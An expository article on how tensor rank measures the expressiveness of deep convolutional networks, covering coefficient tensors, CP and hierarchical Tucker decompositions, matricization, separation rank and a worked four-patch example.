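# Measuring the Expressiveness of Deep Convolutional Networks by Tensor Rank

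## Why expressiveness is studied through a tensor

The expressiveness of a neural network is the range of functions that a network of a given size can represent with any choice of weights. Researchers have measured it in several ways, mostly to try to explain why networks with many layers do better than networks with few. One approach applies to convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images. It represents the whole network as a single large array of numbers, called a tensor, and uses matrix rank to measure how strongly the network can relate one part of its input to another. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015) laid the foundation for this approach.

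A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and usually passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, the activation. Training adjusts the weights. A grey-scale image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 1,024 numbers, so a layer that connected every pixel to each of 1,024 outputs would need 1,048,576 weights. Convolutional networks need far fewer because they use locality and weight sharing. Under *locality*, each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, say 3 by 3 pixels, so it needs 9 weights and the layer needs about 9,200. Under *weight sharing*, the layer uses the same 9 weights at every position, so it needs only 9 in total. (A real layer runs many such filters side by side, and the output of each one is a channel.) Cohen and colleagues give the usual reasons for this design, which are that nearby pixels tend to be correlated and that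 a pattern often means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. *Pooling* then shrinks the result by replacing the values in each small window with one value, commonly their maximum or average. For example, 2-by-2 windows reduce a 32-by-32 grid to 16 by 16.

Cutting the image into patches helps with the tensor analysis. Using patches of 4 by 4 pixels gives 64 patches, each a list of 16 numbers, and the network becomes a function of these 64 lists. If each pooling step merges neighbouring positions in pairs, six steps reduce the 64 positions to one.

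### What a network can represent, what training finds, what carries over

Expressiveness only partly determines how well a network works. *On Expressiveness and Optimization in Deep Learning* (Cohen, 2018) splits the error of a trained network into three parts. The first is approximation error, which arises because the best function the architecture can represent may fall short of the ideal one. This is the subject of expressiveness. The second is estimation error, which arises because the function that best fits a finite set of training examples may not be the best one overall. This is the subject of generalisation, which is how well a trained network does on data outside its training set. The third part arises because training may stop at a function that does not fit the examples as well as possible, and this is the subject of optimisation.

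In classical machine learning the optimisation problem is convex, so training finds the best fit more or less reliably. A richer set of functions then lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. In deep networks, by contrast, many different weights fit the training data, but only some of the resulting functions generalise, and in Cohen's account enlarging the set of functions can reduce both errors at once. Greater expressiveness therefore implies neither better nor worse performance on new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) still treats approximation, optimisation and generalisation as separate theories, each with its own assumptions.

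Expressiveness also has to be studied in relation to network size. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) reviews the classical universal approximation theorems, which show that a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes, provided that its activation is not a polynomial and that it has enough units. If size did not matter, depth would therefore add nothing. But the theorems do not limit how many units may be needed, and Berzal adds that they guarantee neither that training will find the right weights nor that the result will generalise. A theory of depth therefore has to compare the sizes that deep and shallow networks need to compute the same function. Cohen and colleagues speak of *depth efficiency* when a deep network of modest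 size computes a function for which a shallow network would need super-polynomial size, meaning a size that outgrows every fixed power of the deep network's.

### Tensors, rank and measure zero

A tensor here is an array of numbers. A list has one index, a matrix has two, and a tensor can have any number. Each index is a *mode*, the number of modes is the *order* of the tensor, and the number of values an index can take is the *dimension* of that mode. A colour image stored as 32 rows, 32 columns and 3 colours is a tensor of order 3, with dimensions 32, 32 and 3. The tensor that describes a network is different and much larger. It has one mode for every patch, so its order is 64 in the example above. Even if each mode had dimension 2, the tensor would hold $2^{64}$ entries, about 18 billion billion.

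The *outer product* builds larger arrays out of lists by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the other:

$$(1,2)\otimes(3,4)=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\6&8\end{pmatrix}$$

Taking another outer product, with $(5,6)$, gives a tensor of order 3 with eight entries. For example, the entry at position $(2,1,2)$ is $2\cdot 3\cdot 6=36$.

The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. The matrix above has rank 1 because its second row is twice its first. Adding $(1,0)\otimes(0,1)$ turns the 4 into a 5, and the new matrix has rank 2 because no multiple of $(3,5)$ equals $(6,8)$. Each entry of a rank-1 matrix is the product of a factor that depends only on the row and a factor that depends only on the column. Higher rank means that the choices of row and column interact.

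A low-rank array can also be described with few numbers. *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (Cohen, Sharir and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a matrix with a million rows and a million columns. It has $10^{12}$ entries, but if its rank is at most 5, it can be written as the product of two matrices with $10^7$ entries in total. Similarly, a network uses a manageable number of weights to determine a tensor that is too large to store.

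The definition of rank extends to higher-order tensors as the smallest number of outer products of several lists that add up to the tensor. Matrix rank can be computed with routine linear algebra, but Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, note that finding a decomposition into the fewest outer products is NP-hard for tensors in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

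The last term, *measure zero*, describes a set that takes up no volume in the space around it. A line segment has length but no area, so it has measure zero in the plane, and a point drawn at random from any continuous distribution over the plane has probability zero of landing on it. Matrices of deficient rank also form a set of measure zero. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ has rank below 2 exactly when $ad-bc=0$, and four numbers drawn at random satisfy this equation with probability zero. Hence "almost all" 2-by-2 matrices have rank 2. More generally, a polynomial in any number of variables is either zero everywhere or non-zero almost everywhere, so a single example where it is non-zero proves that it is non-zero for almost all values.

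A set of measure zero can still contain matrices, however, and matrices outside it can be very close to it. This one contains the matrix with rows $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$. The matrix with rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.001)$ has rank 2, but changing a single entry by 0.001 reduces its rank to 1.

### What earlier measures counted

Much of the earlier work on ordinary networks looked for a quantity that grows faster when one adds layers than when one adds units to a layer. For the most common activation, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which returns $\max\{0,z\}$, one candidate is the number of *linear regions*. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) counts how many pieces there can be. It explains the effect of depth as folding. Taking the absolute value of both coordinates of the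 plane folds the four quadrants onto one another, so whatever the next layer does to the folded plane appears in all four. Further layers fold again and multiply the copies.

With two inputs, a single layer of 8 units can produce at most $1+8+28=37$ regions. If the 8 units are split into two layers of 4, the lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues guarantees that some choice of weights yields at least 44. With 16 units, the maximum is 137 for one layer and at least 704 for four layers of 4. Depth's advantage depends on the input dimension being small. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that shallow networks have the larger maximum once the input dimension exceeds the number of units.

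Matus Telgarsky counted oscillations instead. In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), he noted that adding two sawtooth functions with $k$ and $l$ pieces gives at most $k+l$ pieces, while composing them can give $kl$. Widening a layer corresponds to addition and adding layers corresponds to composition, so depth can increase the number of pieces faster than width. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), he proved that for every $k$ there is a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units that no ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units can approximate with an average error below $1/64$ on the unit cube. For $k=20$, the deep network has about 24,000 units, while a network of 20 layers would need more than a million to get below that error. This result, too, depends on how one measures size. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) includes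 a theorem that depth's advantage on the sawtooth disappears when size is measured by a norm instead of the number of units.

Another measure is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the largest number of points to which a class of classifiers can assign every possible combination of yes and no. Rules of the form "yes if $x$ is at least $a$" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label, but no such rule labels the left of two points yes and the right one no. For ReLU networks with $W$ weights in $L$ layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension lies between constant multiples of $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$. For a fixed number of weights, it therefore grows roughly in proportion to depth, far more slowly than the exponential growth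 in the region counts.

### The two gaps

Cohen and colleagues found two gaps in the literature in 2015. The first was that no existing result took account of locality, weight sharing and pooling, although the most successful networks of the day were convolutional and had all three. Telgarsky's 2016 theorem covers convolutional networks only as the shallow networks in its comparison, and the deep network that outperforms them is an ordinary ReLU network. Later work on region counting has narrowed this gap. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extended the counts to convolutional layers, and *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) cites rigorous counts from 2024 for convolutional networks with various kinds of pooling.

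The other gap, which seems more serious, is that the earlier theorems do not show how often depth helps. They establish that a small deep network can compute some function that a shallow network could compute only if it were impractically large. But such functions could be rare, and a shallow network might suffice for nearly everything else a deep one computes. Montúfar and colleagues acknowledged that randomly drawn weights reach their region counts with a probability that is above zero but may be very small. Telgarsky noted that his main theorem gives only one hard network for each $k$.

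Later evidence supports the worry, at least for linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a ReLU network with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. When they trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the count stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value throughout. The sawtooth construction fits $2^n$ teeth into $3n+4$ units, but most of that structure vanished when Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases. Exponential region counts therefore depend on carefully chosen weights. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues proved that depth efficiency holds for almost all weights in their own class of convolutional networks. The two findings do not conflict,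 since they concern different networks and different quantities, but they show that conclusions about expressiveness depend heavily on what is measured.

The tensor addresses both gaps. Its entries can be rearranged as a matrix, whose rank is computable. Claims about the rank for "almost all weights" can be proved because a polynomial is either zero everywhere or nonzero almost everywhere. Each mode of the tensor corresponds to an input patch, so dividing the modes into two groups also divides the image regions into two groups. The rank of the resulting matrix therefore relates to specific parts of the image, unlike a count of linear regions or a VC dimension. However, the approach restricts the networks that can be studied. The correspondence is exact for convolutional arithmetic circuits, which use linear activations and pool by multiplying values, and Borsoi and colleagues caution that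 results for architectures so closely tied to tensors do not necessarily hold for more common ones.

One first writes the network's function as a coefficient tensor, the array that determines the function once the first layer is given. One then divides the input patches into two groups and finds the rank of the matrix that this partition produces. Under suitable conditions, this rank equals the function's separation rank, which measures how far the function is from splitting into a product of one factor for each group. The next step is to derive upper and lower bounds on the rank from the network's depth, pooling and channel widths. The last is to ask what those bounds mean for a trained network.

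## Writing the network as one coefficient tensor

After its first layer, a convolutional arithmetic circuit computes only weighted sums and products. Expanding the whole network gives a single sum of products, whose coefficients are the entries of the tensor.

### The layers of the circuit

The input is a list of $N$ patches $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each consisting of $s$ numbers. The patches may overlap. *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* (Cohen and Shashua, 2016) uses a 32-by-32 colour image with a 5-by-5 patch around every pixel, so $N=1024$ and $s=5\cdot5\cdot3=75$.

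The first layer applies the same $M$ *representation functions* $f_1,\dots,f_M$ to every patch. A common choice is $f_d(x)=\sigma(w_d\cdot x+b_d)$, a weighted sum followed by an activation $\sigma$ such as ReLU. This choice makes the first layer an ordinary convolutional layer. Gaussian functions are another option. Either way, the layer produces $M$ channels with $N$ values each, and the rest of the network depends on the image only through these $MN$ numbers.

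Each hidden layer has two steps. The first is a *1-by-1 convolution*, which takes the values of all channels at one position and forms several weighted sums of them, one for each new channel. The second is *product pooling*, which works within each channel separately and replaces the values in each non-overlapping window with their product. Hidden layers follow one another until a single position remains. For each class $y$, the output layer then computes a score $h_y$, which is a weighted sum of the channels at that position. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score.

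### Multiplying out the brackets

Take two patches, two representation functions and one hidden channel, with weights $(a_1,a_2)$ at the first patch and $(b_1,b_2)$ at the second. After pooling, the channel holds

$$\bigl(a_1f_1(x_1)+a_2f_2(x_1)\bigr)\bigl(b_1f_1(x_2)+b_2f_2(x_2)\bigr).$$

Multiplying this out gives a sum of four products of the form $f_i(x_1)f_j(x_2)$ with coefficients $a_ib_j$. The coefficients form the matrix $(a_1,a_2)\otimes(b_1,b_2)$, which has rank 1 (or 0 if either list is all zeros). A second channel contributes another outer product, and the output layer computes a weighted sum of the two.

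The same thing happens in a network of any size. Call the patches on which a node's value depends its *receptive field*. Every node computes a weighted sum of products, and each product contains exactly one representation function for every patch in the receptive field. A 1-by-1 convolution adds up such sums over the same patches, so it adds up their coefficients. Pooling multiplies sums over separate sets of patches, so it combines their coefficient arrays by an outer product, which adds their orders. Cohen and Shashua carry this induction through to the output and obtain

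$$h_y(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\sum_{d_1,\dots,d_N=1}^{M}A^y_{d_1\dots d_N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}f_{d_i}(x_i).$$

Here $A^y$ is the *coefficient tensor* of class $y$. It has one mode per patch, each of dimension $M$, and the index $d_i$ specifies which representation function is applied to patch $i$ in a given term. Since the network only adds and multiplies, every entry of $A^y$ is a polynomial in the weights. The derivation requires windows that do not overlap. If two windows shared patch 3, later pooling could produce a term such as $f_1(x_3)f_2(x_3)$, but the formula allows only one function of each patch per term.

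Borsoi and colleagues write the same score as the inner product of $A^y$ and a rank-1 tensor with entries $\prod_i f_{d_i}(x_i)$. To compute it, they multiply the two tensors entry by entry and add up the results. For fixed representation functions, the image affects only the rank-1 tensor and the weights affect only $A^y$.

If the representation functions are also linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, Cohen and colleagues show that two score functions are identical only if their coefficient tensors are. One can therefore study the function by studying the tensor. Different weights can still produce the same tensor. For example, doubling a channel's weights at one patch and halving them at another patch in the same pooling window changes neither the product nor the tensor.

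### An example with four patches

Suppose there are four patches, $x_1,\dots,x_4$, each a single bit, 0 or 1. Let the $M=2$ representation functions be $f_1(b)=b$ and $f_2(b)=1-b$. The network should output 1 if $x_1=x_2$ and $x_3=x_4$, and 0 otherwise.

Two bits are equal exactly when $x_1x_2+(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$ is 1. This expression is $f_1(x_1)f_1(x_2)+f_2(x_1)f_2(x_2)$, so its coefficient matrix is the 2-by-2 identity matrix $I$. The desired function multiplies it by the same expression in $x_3$ and $x_4$, and the coefficient tensor is therefore

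$$A=I\otimes I,\qquad A_{d_1d_2d_3d_4}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }d_1=d_2\text{ and }d_3=d_4,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Four of its 16 entries equal 1, those at $(1,1,1,1)$, $(1,1,2,2)$, $(2,2,1,1)$ and $(2,2,2,2)$. For bits, the tensor is the function's truth table, because exactly one of $b$ and $1-b$ equals 1, and so each input makes one of the 16 products equal to 1 and the other 15 equal to 0. Every function of four bits therefore has a coefficient tensor of this kind.

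A circuit with two hidden layers and pooling windows of size 2 computes the function. Its first convolution has $r_0=2$ channels, which pass on the two representation channels. Pooling then multiplies patch 1 by patch 2 and patch 3 by patch 4. The second convolution has one channel, which adds the two channels it receives, and the last pooling step multiplies the two remaining values. The output weight is 1.

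| Stage | Input 1, 1, 0, 0 | Input 1, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, channel $b$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Representation, channel $1-b$ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| First pooling, channel 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First pooling, channel 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Second convolution | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Second pooling and output | 1 | 0 |

### A tensor that nobody stores

With $M$ choices for each of $N$ indices, the tensor has $M^N$ entries, which is $10^{128}$ for 64 patches and 100 representation functions. If every pixel of a 100 by 100 grey-scale image is a separate input, as in an example from Cohen and colleagues, the tensor has $M^{10{,}000}$ entries. A pass through the network computes the score directly from the $MN$ representation values without listing these entries, and the tensor is used only in proofs about the network.

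Cohen and colleagues argue that a hundred is a realistic value for $M$. With unlimited $M$, the score formula can approximate any square-integrable function of the patches. For natural images, they cite a finding that a mixture of 64 Gaussians describes small patches, from 2 by 2 up to 16 by 16 pixels, almost as well as a larger mixture does. If every patch lies close to one of $M$ templates, and we choose $f_d$ to be zero on every template except the $d$-th, then each combination of templates leaves only one non-zero product in the score formula, as in the truth table. We can then set the matching tensor entry to whatever value gives the right score.

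Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption about templates is restrictive and holds only approximately. Their argument also requires choosing all $M^N$ entries separately, which no network of feasible size can do. The tensors that a network can produce depend on how its layers build them.

### One hidden layer gives a CP decomposition

The *CP decomposition* (for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC) writes a tensor as a sum of outer products of lists:

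$$A^y=\sum_{z=1}^{Z}a^y_z\;a^{z,1}\otimes a^{z,2}\otimes\cdots\otimes a^{z,N}.$$

Each $a^{z,i}$ is a list of $M$ numbers. The smallest possible $Z$ is the tensor's rank, called its *CP rank* to distinguish it from the rank of a matrix. Substituting this expression into the score formula and putting the brackets back gives

$$h_y(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\sum_{z=1}^{Z}a^y_z\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(\sum_{d=1}^{M}a^{z,i}_d f_d(x_i)\Bigr).$$

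This is a network with one hidden layer. The inner sum is the 1-by-1 convolution at patch $i$ in channel $z$. The product is *global pooling*, which multiplies together the values at all positions of a channel. The outer sum is the output layer. A shallow circuit with $Z$ channels is therefore equivalent to a CP decomposition with $Z$ terms. All classes use the same lists $a^{z,i}$ and differ only in their output weights.

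In the four-patch example, multiplying out the two equality tests gives four products, such as $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, so four channels suffice. More generally, $Z=M^N$ channels can represent any tensor, with one term for each entry. Cohen and colleagues point out that representing every tensor cannot take far fewer channels, because the CP rank of a typical tensor grows exponentially with its order.

### Pooling in pairs gives a hierarchical Tucker decomposition

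The ordinary *Tucker decomposition* represents a tensor by a smaller core tensor together with one matrix for each mode. The core still has $N$ modes, so, as Borsoi and colleagues note, its size grows exponentially with $N$. The *hierarchical Tucker decomposition*, which Hackbusch and Kühn introduced in 2009, avoids this by building the tensor in stages. *Tucker Decomposition Network* (2019) spells out the case of four modes, which in simplified notation is

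$$P^\gamma=\sum_{\alpha=1}^{r_0}p^\gamma_\alpha\,u^{1,\alpha}\otimes u^{2,\alpha},\qquad Q^\gamma=\sum_{\alpha=1}^{r_0}q^\gamma_\alpha\,u^{3,\alpha}\otimes u^{4,\alpha},\qquad A^y=\sum_{\gamma=1}^{r_1}c^y_\gamma\,P^\gamma\otimes Q^\gamma.$$

The list $u^{i,\alpha}$ contains the weights of the first convolution at patch $i$ in channel $\alpha$. The numbers $p$ and $q$ are the weights of the second convolution at the left and right pairs, and $c$ contains the output weights. Substituting into the score formula one line at a time, as before, turns each sum into a weighted sum over channels and each outer product into a multiplication inside a pooling window. For the example, we set $u^{i,1}=(1,0)$ and $u^{i,2}=(0,1)$ at all four patches, $r_1=1$, and every remaining weight to 1. Then $P=Q=I$ and $A=I\otimes I$.

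For $N=2^L$ patches, the construction uses $L=\log_2N$ hidden layers and doubles the tensor order at each one, combining lists into matrices, then matrices into tensors of order 4, and so on. The order in which modes merge forms a tree, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes the full factorisation as a composition of many local factorisations, each at its own place in the tree. Changing the pooling windows changes the tree. Windows of four positions, such as the 2-by-2 squares common in image networks, give four branches at every node and $\log_4N$ layers. Global pooling joins all the patches in one step and gives the CP decomposition.

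The circuit uses a slightly restricted form of the decomposition. In the general form, channel 1 of the left pair could also multiply channel 2 of the right pair, with its own weight. Cohen and colleagues exclude such cross terms so that pooling stays within one channel, as in ordinary convolutional networks, and they state that their theorems also hold without the restriction.

The correspondence extends beyond convolutional networks. *What Is the Relationship Between Tensor Factorizations and Circuits* (Loconte, Mari and colleagues, 2025) expresses the popular tensor factorisations as circuits made of sums and products. *From Tensor Networks to Tractable Circuits, and Back* (Quist, Farreras and colleagues, 2026) establishes equivalences between classes of tensor networks and classes of circuits for functions of binary inputs, such as the one in the four-patch example.

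### Counting the weights

With $Y$ classes, the shallow circuit has $NMZ+ZY$ weights after the representation layer. The deep one, with $r$ channels in every hidden layer, has $NMr+(N-2)r^2+Yr$. The middle term comes from the later convolutions, which act at $N/2$, $N/4$ and finally 2 positions. For 64 patches, 100 representation functions, 100 channels and 10 classes, the shallow circuit has 641,000 weights and the deep one has 1,261,000, while each class's tensor has $10^{128}$ entries. A small circuit can have more weights than its tensor has entries, as in the four-patch example, where the deep circuit has 21 weights and the tensor has 16 entries. A larger version that tested 32 pairs of bits for equality would have 351 weights, and its tensor would have $2^{64}$ entries.

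The deep circuit can reproduce any shallow one with the same number of channels. Its first convolution copies the shallow circuit's lists, its later convolutions pass every channel on unchanged, and its output layer copies the output weights. The deep circuit uses about $NZ^2$ more weights than the shallow one. For almost all settings of the deep circuit's weights, a shallow circuit must be exponentially larger to replace it.

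### What weight sharing rules out

So far each position has had its own weights, an arrangement that practitioners call a locally connected layer. In the shallow circuit, weight sharing makes the lists $a^{z,1},\dots,a^{z,N}$ equal, and the decomposition becomes

$$A^y=\sum_{z=1}^{Z}a^y_z\;a^z\otimes a^z\otimes\cdots\otimes a^z.$$

Such a tensor is *symmetric*, which means that reordering the indices of an entry never changes its value. Shuffling the patches therefore does not change the score. But exchanging patches 2 and 3 in the example turns "$x_1=x_2$ and $x_3=x_4$" into a different function, "$x_1=x_3$ and $x_2=x_4$". So a shallow circuit with shared weights cannot compute the example function, however many channels it has.

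The deep circuit computes this function with shared weights, since the solution above already uses the same weights at every position. The deep circuit also loses its universality when weights are shared, but Cohen and colleagues stress that its tensors need not be symmetric. They conclude that it can model location, which they offer as one reason weight sharing works well in deep networks.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because with shared weights both sides of every pooling window contribute the same tensor, so swapping the sides does not change the score. For four patches, 8 of the 24 possible orderings always give the same score. In a larger image, if the last pooling step joins the left and right halves, swapping the two halves does not change the score. The deep circuit's score therefore depends on which patches are grouped together in the tree, but not on which of two merging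 groups comes first.

Weight sharing has little effect on the analysis of ranks. Cohen and Shashua assume shared weights because that is the usual practice. They drop the assumption only when comparing depths, because that comparison requires the shallow circuit to be able to reproduce the deep one's function at some width, however large.

### SimNets, the form that researchers trained

Long products can be too small for a computer to represent. Multiplying a thousand values of about 0.1 gives $10^{-1000}$, far below the smallest number that double-precision arithmetic can hold. The usual remedy is to work with logarithms, which turn a product into a sum and a weighted sum into the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This requires all values to be non-negative. Cohen and colleagues show that the network remains universal under this restriction, because adding the same constant to every class's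 tensor can make all entries positive without changing which class scores highest. However, a decomposition with only non-negative weights may need more terms.

In this form the circuits belong to an architecture that is older than the tensor analysis. Cohen and Shashua (2014), in *SimNets*, replaced the weighted sums of a convolutional network with a more general measure of similarity between a patch and a template, and its activation and pooling with an operator called MEX:

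$$\mathrm{MEX}_\beta\{c_1,\dots,c_n\}=\frac1\beta\log\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\beta c_i}\Bigr).$$

As $\beta$ grows, MEX approaches the maximum of its inputs, and as $\beta$ goes to zero, it approaches their average. The average of the logarithms of $n$ numbers is $1/n$ times the logarithm of their product, so average pooling in a SimNet can act as product pooling in a circuit. With $\beta=1$ and offsets added to its inputs, MEX computes the logarithm of a weighted sum, up to a constant.

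Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *Deep SimNets*, tested the architecture on small colour images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of objects, a two-layer SimNet with 64,600 parameters classified 85.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 81.1% for a standard compact convolutional network with 145,600 parameters. On photographs of house numbers the two were about equal, at 93.8% and 94%. A large three-layer SimNet reached 92.18% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.75% for the best comparable network at the time. These results show that the wider SimNet family could compete with the convolutional networks of the time, particularly at small sizes. They are weaker evidence for the circuit itself, because the two-layer SimNet used overlapping max pooling between its layers and the three-layer one used both max and average pooling.

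### The coefficient tensor is not the convolution kernel

Engineers also use tensor decompositions to compress convolutional networks, but they decompose a different tensor. The weights of one convolutional layer form a *kernel* of order 4, with modes for output channels, input channels, height and width. *Distribution-Aware Tensor Decomposition for Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kalle, Rudkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes how a CP decomposition of the kernel with $R$ terms replaces the layer with four smaller convolutions in a row. For $T$ output channels, $S$ input channels and filters of height $H$ and width $W$, the number of weights falls from $TSHW$ to $R(T+S+H+W)$. With 256 input and 256 output channels, 3-by-3 filters and $R=100$, this reduces the number from 589,824 to 51,800.

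Low-rank compression of this kind aims to replace a trained layer with a smaller one that does nearly the same job. Kalle and colleagues judge the result by how much the layer's output changes on real data, whereas older methods compared only the weights. The rank they choose describes a single layer, and none of the kernel's modes corresponds to a patch of the image. In the four-patch circuit with shared weights, the first kernel is the 2-by-2 identity matrix and the second is a row of two ones. A circuit that tested 32 pairs of bits could use the same two kernels in its first two layers, but its coefficient tensor would have 64 modes instead of 4.

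## Choosing a partition and computing the rank across it

The rank of the matrix made from a coefficient tensor depends on both the tensor and how one divides the patches. The same tensor can have the lowest possible rank across one division and the highest possible rank across another.

### From tensor to matrix

An *input partition* $(I,J)$ splits the $N$ patches into two disjoint groups, $I$ and $J$. The *matricization* of a tensor $A$ with respect to $(I,J)$, written $[\![A]\!]_{I,J}$, is a matrix with one row for every combination of the indices in $I$ and one column for every combination of the indices in $J$. The entry $A_{d_1\dots d_N}$ goes in the row given by its indices in $I$ and the column given by its indices in $J$. The matrix has $M^{|I|}$ rows and $M^{|J|}$ columns, so its rank is at most $M^{\min\{|I|,|J|\}}$.

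Cohen and colleagues give an example with five modes, split into $I=\{2,3,5\}$ and $J=\{1,4\}$. Reordering the modes as 2, 3, 5, 1, 4 and then reshaping the array into $M^3$ rows and $M^2$ columns takes two commands in common numerical software and leaves the value of every entry unchanged. With $M=2$, the 32 entries fill an 8-by-4 matrix of rank at most 4. Reordering the rows or columns does not affect the rank, and neither does exchanging $I$ and $J$, which transposes the matrix.

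Four patches allow 7 partitions into two non-empty groups, and 64 patches allow about $9\times10^{18}$, so researchers pick a few that suit their question. The *interleaved partition* separates the odd-numbered patches from the even-numbered ones. The *halves partition* separates the first half of the patches from the second. Cohen and Shashua number the patches of an image one 2-by-2 block at a time, so the interleaved partition becomes a checkerboard and the halves partition separates the top of the image from the bottom. *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement* (Levine, Yakira and colleagues, 2017) recommends the checkerboard for natural images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly related, and a left–right division for symmetric images such as faces.

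Neither partition isolates one kind of dependence. A test of whether patches 1 and 64 are equal crosses the interleaved partition, though the patches are far apart, and a test of whether patches 32 and 33 are equal crosses the halves partition, though they are adjacent in the numbering. *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues, 2023) uses a more systematic set, called *canonical partitions*. Each one separates a block of patches that pairwise pooling merges from all the other patches. For 64 patches, this gives 125 different partitions with two non-empty groups, including the halves partition but not the interleaved one.

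### The four-patch tensor, arranged twice

The tensor of the four-patch function, which tests whether $x_1=x_2$ and $x_3=x_4$, has a 1 wherever $d_1=d_2$ and $d_3=d_4$. With rows and columns in the order $(1,1),(1,2),(2,1),(2,2)$, the interleaved and halves partitions give

$$[\![A]\!]_{\{1,3\},\{2,4\}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad [\![A]\!]_{\{1,2\},\{3,4\}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

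In the first matrix, the row is $(d_1,d_3)$ and the column is $(d_2,d_4)$, so an entry is 1 exactly when the row and column indices are equal. This is the identity matrix, which has the maximum rank of 4. In the second matrix, the row is $(d_1,d_2)$ and the column is $(d_3,d_4)$, so an entry is 1 exactly when $d_1=d_2$ and $d_3=d_4$. The first and last rows are equal and the others are zero, so the rank is 1. The rank is higher in the first matrix because its partition separates the patches that the function relates, $d_1$ from $d_2$ and $d_3$ from $d_4$.

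Of the other five partitions, the one that groups patches 1 and 4 against 2 and 3 also splits both pairs and has rank 4. The four that set a single patch against the other three split one pair each and have rank 2. These ranks follow from a rule that Cohen and Shashua use throughout their proofs. Matricizing an outer product of two tensors gives the *Kronecker product* of their matricizations, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two ranks, so each equality test contributes a factor of 2 if the partition splits its pair and 1 if it does not. For the version with 32 pairs of bits, the interleaved partition gives rank $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion, while the halves partition still gives rank 1.

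The ranks of these matrices also determine the tensor's CP rank. Under any partition, a CP decomposition with $Z$ terms becomes a sum of $Z$ rank-1 matrices, so, as Cohen and colleagues state, no matricization can have rank higher than $Z$. The four-patch tensor therefore needs at least four terms, and four suffice, so its CP rank is exactly 4.

In general, the two kinds of rank differ more. According to a formula in the review by Borsoi and colleagues, almost every complex tensor of size 10 by 10 by 10 has CP rank 36. Arranging such a tensor with one mode as rows and the other two as columns gives a 10-by-100 matrix, whose rank is at most 10. CP rank is also hard to compute, and because it is a single number for the whole tensor, it cannot show which patches depend on which. Matrix rank is easy to compute only if the matrix fits in memory. A 64-patch circuit with 100 representation functions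 has a halves matrix with $10^{64}$ rows, so for realistic networks researchers have to derive bounds on the rank from the architecture.

### Separation rank

The rank of the matrix describes coefficients. To say what it means for the function itself, Cohen and Shashua use the *separation rank*. For a score function $h$ and a partition $(I,J)$, it is the smallest $R$ for which

$$h(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\sum_{\nu=1}^{R}g_\nu(x_I)\,g'_\nu(x_J),$$

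where $x_I$ stands for the patches in $I$ and $x_J$ for those in $J$. Each term is a product of one function that depends only on the first group and one that depends only on the second. The zero function has separation rank 0.

Separation rank comes from numerical analysis. In *Numerical operator calculus in higher dimensions*, Beylkin and Mohlenkamp (2002) wanted to compute with functions of many variables without the amount of computation growing exponentially with the number of variables. They approximated a function of $d$ variables by a sum of $r$ terms, each a product of $d$ functions of one variable, and called $r$ the separation rank. Their version separates all the variables from one another and allows a chosen error, whereas the version for networks separates two groups of variables and requires exact equality.

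Their example of $\sin(x_1+\dots+x_d)$ shows how much the first difference matters. Expanding it with the usual angle-sum formulas takes $2^{d-1}$ terms, or 512 for $d=10$. Their algorithm produced an identity with only $d$ terms. When the variables are split into two groups, two terms are enough for any $d$, because $\sin(a+b)=\sin a\cos b+\cos a\sin b$, where $a$ is the sum of the variables in one group and $b$ the sum in the other.

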